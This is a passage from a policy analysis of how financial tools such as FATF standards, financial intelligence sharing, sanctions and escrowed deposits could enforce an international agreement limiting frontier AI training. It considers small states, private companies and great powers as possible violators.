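
China's financial intelligence unit was not a member of the Egmont Group as of 2025, although it signed an information-sharing agreement with FinCEN in 2015. Financial intelligence units mainly share information about money laundering, terrorism and related crimes, and training a large model is not a crime in most countries. An AI agreement would have to require every member state to make violations a crime and to let its unit share records with treaty inspectors. Some governments would resist, because the same records could reveal military suppliers and other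 secrets.

### The standard on proliferation financing

An international AI agreement could use Recommendation 7 of the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), an intergovernmental body that sets rules against money laundering, as a model for financial enforcement. Recommendation 7 requires countries to freeze, without delay, the assets of people and companies that the UN Security Council lists over nuclear, chemical or biological weapons programs. In 2020 FATF began requiring countries and banks to assess the risk that someone will evade these sanctions. More than 200 countries and territories have committed to FATF's standards, and assessors from other governments check how well each one applies them.

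Many countries apply UN proliferation sanctions poorly. FATF reported in June 2025 that only 16 percent of those assessed had shown high or substantial effectiveness. Recognizing an unlisted company that is buying chips for someone else is also harder than checking a published list.

China and the United States, the two countries that matter most, have different weaknesses. In 2019 FATF gave China its lowest effectiveness rating on proliferation sanctions. In 2016 the United States got the highest rating on that measure, but the lowest for preventing criminals from hiding behind companies. In 2025 FinCEN exempted American companies from a new duty to report their owners, so a foreign investigator could still struggle to learn who controls an American company.

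The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) can put pressure on a country without a treaty or a Security Council vote by placing it on a public "gray list" of countries with weak controls on money laundering and terrorist financing. IMF economists estimated in 2021 that listing reduces capital inflows by an average of 7.6 percent of GDP. FATF has listed Turkey, South Africa and the United Arab Emirates, but it decides by consensus and is much less likely to list a great power. It suspended Russia's membership in 2023 but has not blacklisted it, despite repeated requests from Ukraine.

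### A small state

Suppose a small state refuses to join the agreement and orders 10,000 H100s for about $230 million. If the United States, China and the EU were all members, they could together threaten the state's banks with losing access to dollars, yuan and euros. Russian importers could turn to Chinese sellers and yuan, but this state would have no comparable alternative. Barnett thinks diplomatic or economic pressure might be enough to manage a few such states, unless they already had a lot of untracked hardware.

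North Korea is a counterexample. It announced its withdrawal from the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003, tested a weapon in 2006, and continued its program under UN sanctions. It also has ways to raise money that banks cannot block. In February 2025, the FBI accused North Korea of stealing about $1.5 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit, enough to buy more than 60,000 H100s.

But North Korea could produce its own plutonium and uranium, whereas no small state outside the existing supply chain can make advanced AI chips. If all the manufacturers refused to sell, stolen money would buy only what smugglers could obtain. A rich state that had stockpiled chips before the agreement would be harder to constrain, because its chips would keep running even if members froze its investments abroad.

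### A private company in a member state

A government can stop a company on its own territory without sanctions, by cutting off the electricity, seizing the chips or arresting the managers. The draft treaty requires members to penalize prohibited research and forbids them to fund or otherwise assist it.

Financial intelligence would help most when a company spreads its work across borders. In an example from Scher and colleagues, a company in one country has an employee in a second country who operates chips in a third. The first country's financial intelligence unit might see the salary, and the third country's unit might see the rent. Neither payment would look unusual unless the two units compared them.

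Governments might still protect a valuable company. The US Treasury, for example, would need a new law to sanction an American developer that used an American cloud. If a government knowingly let the company keep violating the agreement, other members would have to treat the violation as the state's own.

### A great power

In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) assumes that great powers would have few material reasons to comply and would mainly fear damage to their reputation. *Dial E for Ethical Enforcement* (2026) identifies the same weakness in nuclear enforcement, where states with a Security Council veto can protect themselves and their allies from sanctions. If China violated the agreement, the United States could threaten to sanction Chinese state banks, but imposing those sanctions would severely disrupt world trade.

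If one side violated the agreement, the other side's strongest response would be to leave it too. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) models this as a reason not to cheat, because a violator would expect to gain little if its rival resumed development at once. The threat is weaker if the violator has prepared in secret and the rival needs time to catch up.

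If the United States violated an AI agreement, no other government could cut it off from dollars. In 2018 President Trump withdrew from the Iran nuclear agreement and restored American sanctions, although inspectors had reported that Iran was complying. Britain, France and Germany objected and set up a company called INSTEX to handle trade with Iran without dollars. But European companies mostly obeyed the American sanctions, and INSTEX completed only one publicly known transaction before its owners closed it in 2023.

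Foreign banks help finance American data centers, such as Meta's site in Ohio, and the banks' governments could forbid such lending. Meta could probably replace them with American lenders. Taiwan's chips, South Korea's memory and ASML's machines would be much harder to replace. But Taiwan and South Korea rely on the United States for their defense, which makes them unlikely to withhold supplies.

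Smaller countries have occasionally won concessions from the United States under rules it had accepted. In 2009, World Trade Organization arbitrators authorized Brazil to retaliate against illegal American cotton subsidies. The next year, the United States agreed to pay about $147 million a year into a fund for Brazilian cotton growers. An AI agreement could use arbitrators in the same way, though the United States would give up much more by halting a leading AI project than by paying cotton farmers.

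### Deterrence, speed and willingness to sign

Some argue that sanctions would deter governments tempted to violate an AI agreement. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) treats severe economic sanctions as a baseline but notes that few concrete enforcement proposals exist. Scher and colleagues expect the combined influence of the United States and China to bring nearly all other states into an agreement, with sanctions on some that resist. But in the best-known survey of sanctions, Gary Hufbauer and colleagues judged only about a third of 174 cases at least partly successful, and other scholars consider that figure too high. A one-third success rate would be poor protection if a single dangerous model could cause a catastrophe.

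Others think sanctions are too slow. 10,000 H100s running at 35 percent of full speed would reach the draft treaty's limit in about 3.3 days, before the accused government had to explain itself. Huawei's conviction came 13 years after it misled its bank. Only inspectors on site, or someone able to cut the power, could stop such a short training run.

The objection is weaker if members act before the chips arrive. Finke notes that the fastest-built leading data center took about four months, and that the quickest gigawatt-scale project is scheduled to take 12 months. Lenders could withhold money during that time if members had agreed in advance on what evidence would justify it.

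A third group worries that harsh penalties would keep rivals from signing. Finke argues that governments will want a plausible way out, because their views of AI's risks and benefits may change quickly, and recommends four months' notice for withdrawal. Scher and colleagues would require 12 months and make the departing state surrender or disable its large chip clusters. That would make it harder to leave and immediately start training, but a government that expected to change its mind might never join.

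Financial penalties that relied mainly on dollars would add to Beijing's reluctance, because Washington could then hurt China far more than China could hurt the United States. Deposits that both countries paid in advance to a neutral bank would be more balanced. The 1981 agreement that ended the Iran hostage crisis set up a similar account in the Netherlands, though only Iran had to pay into it. Iran deposited $1 billion to pay American claims and had to replenish the account whenever the balance fell below $500 million. An AI deposit would have to be much larger to deter a great power.
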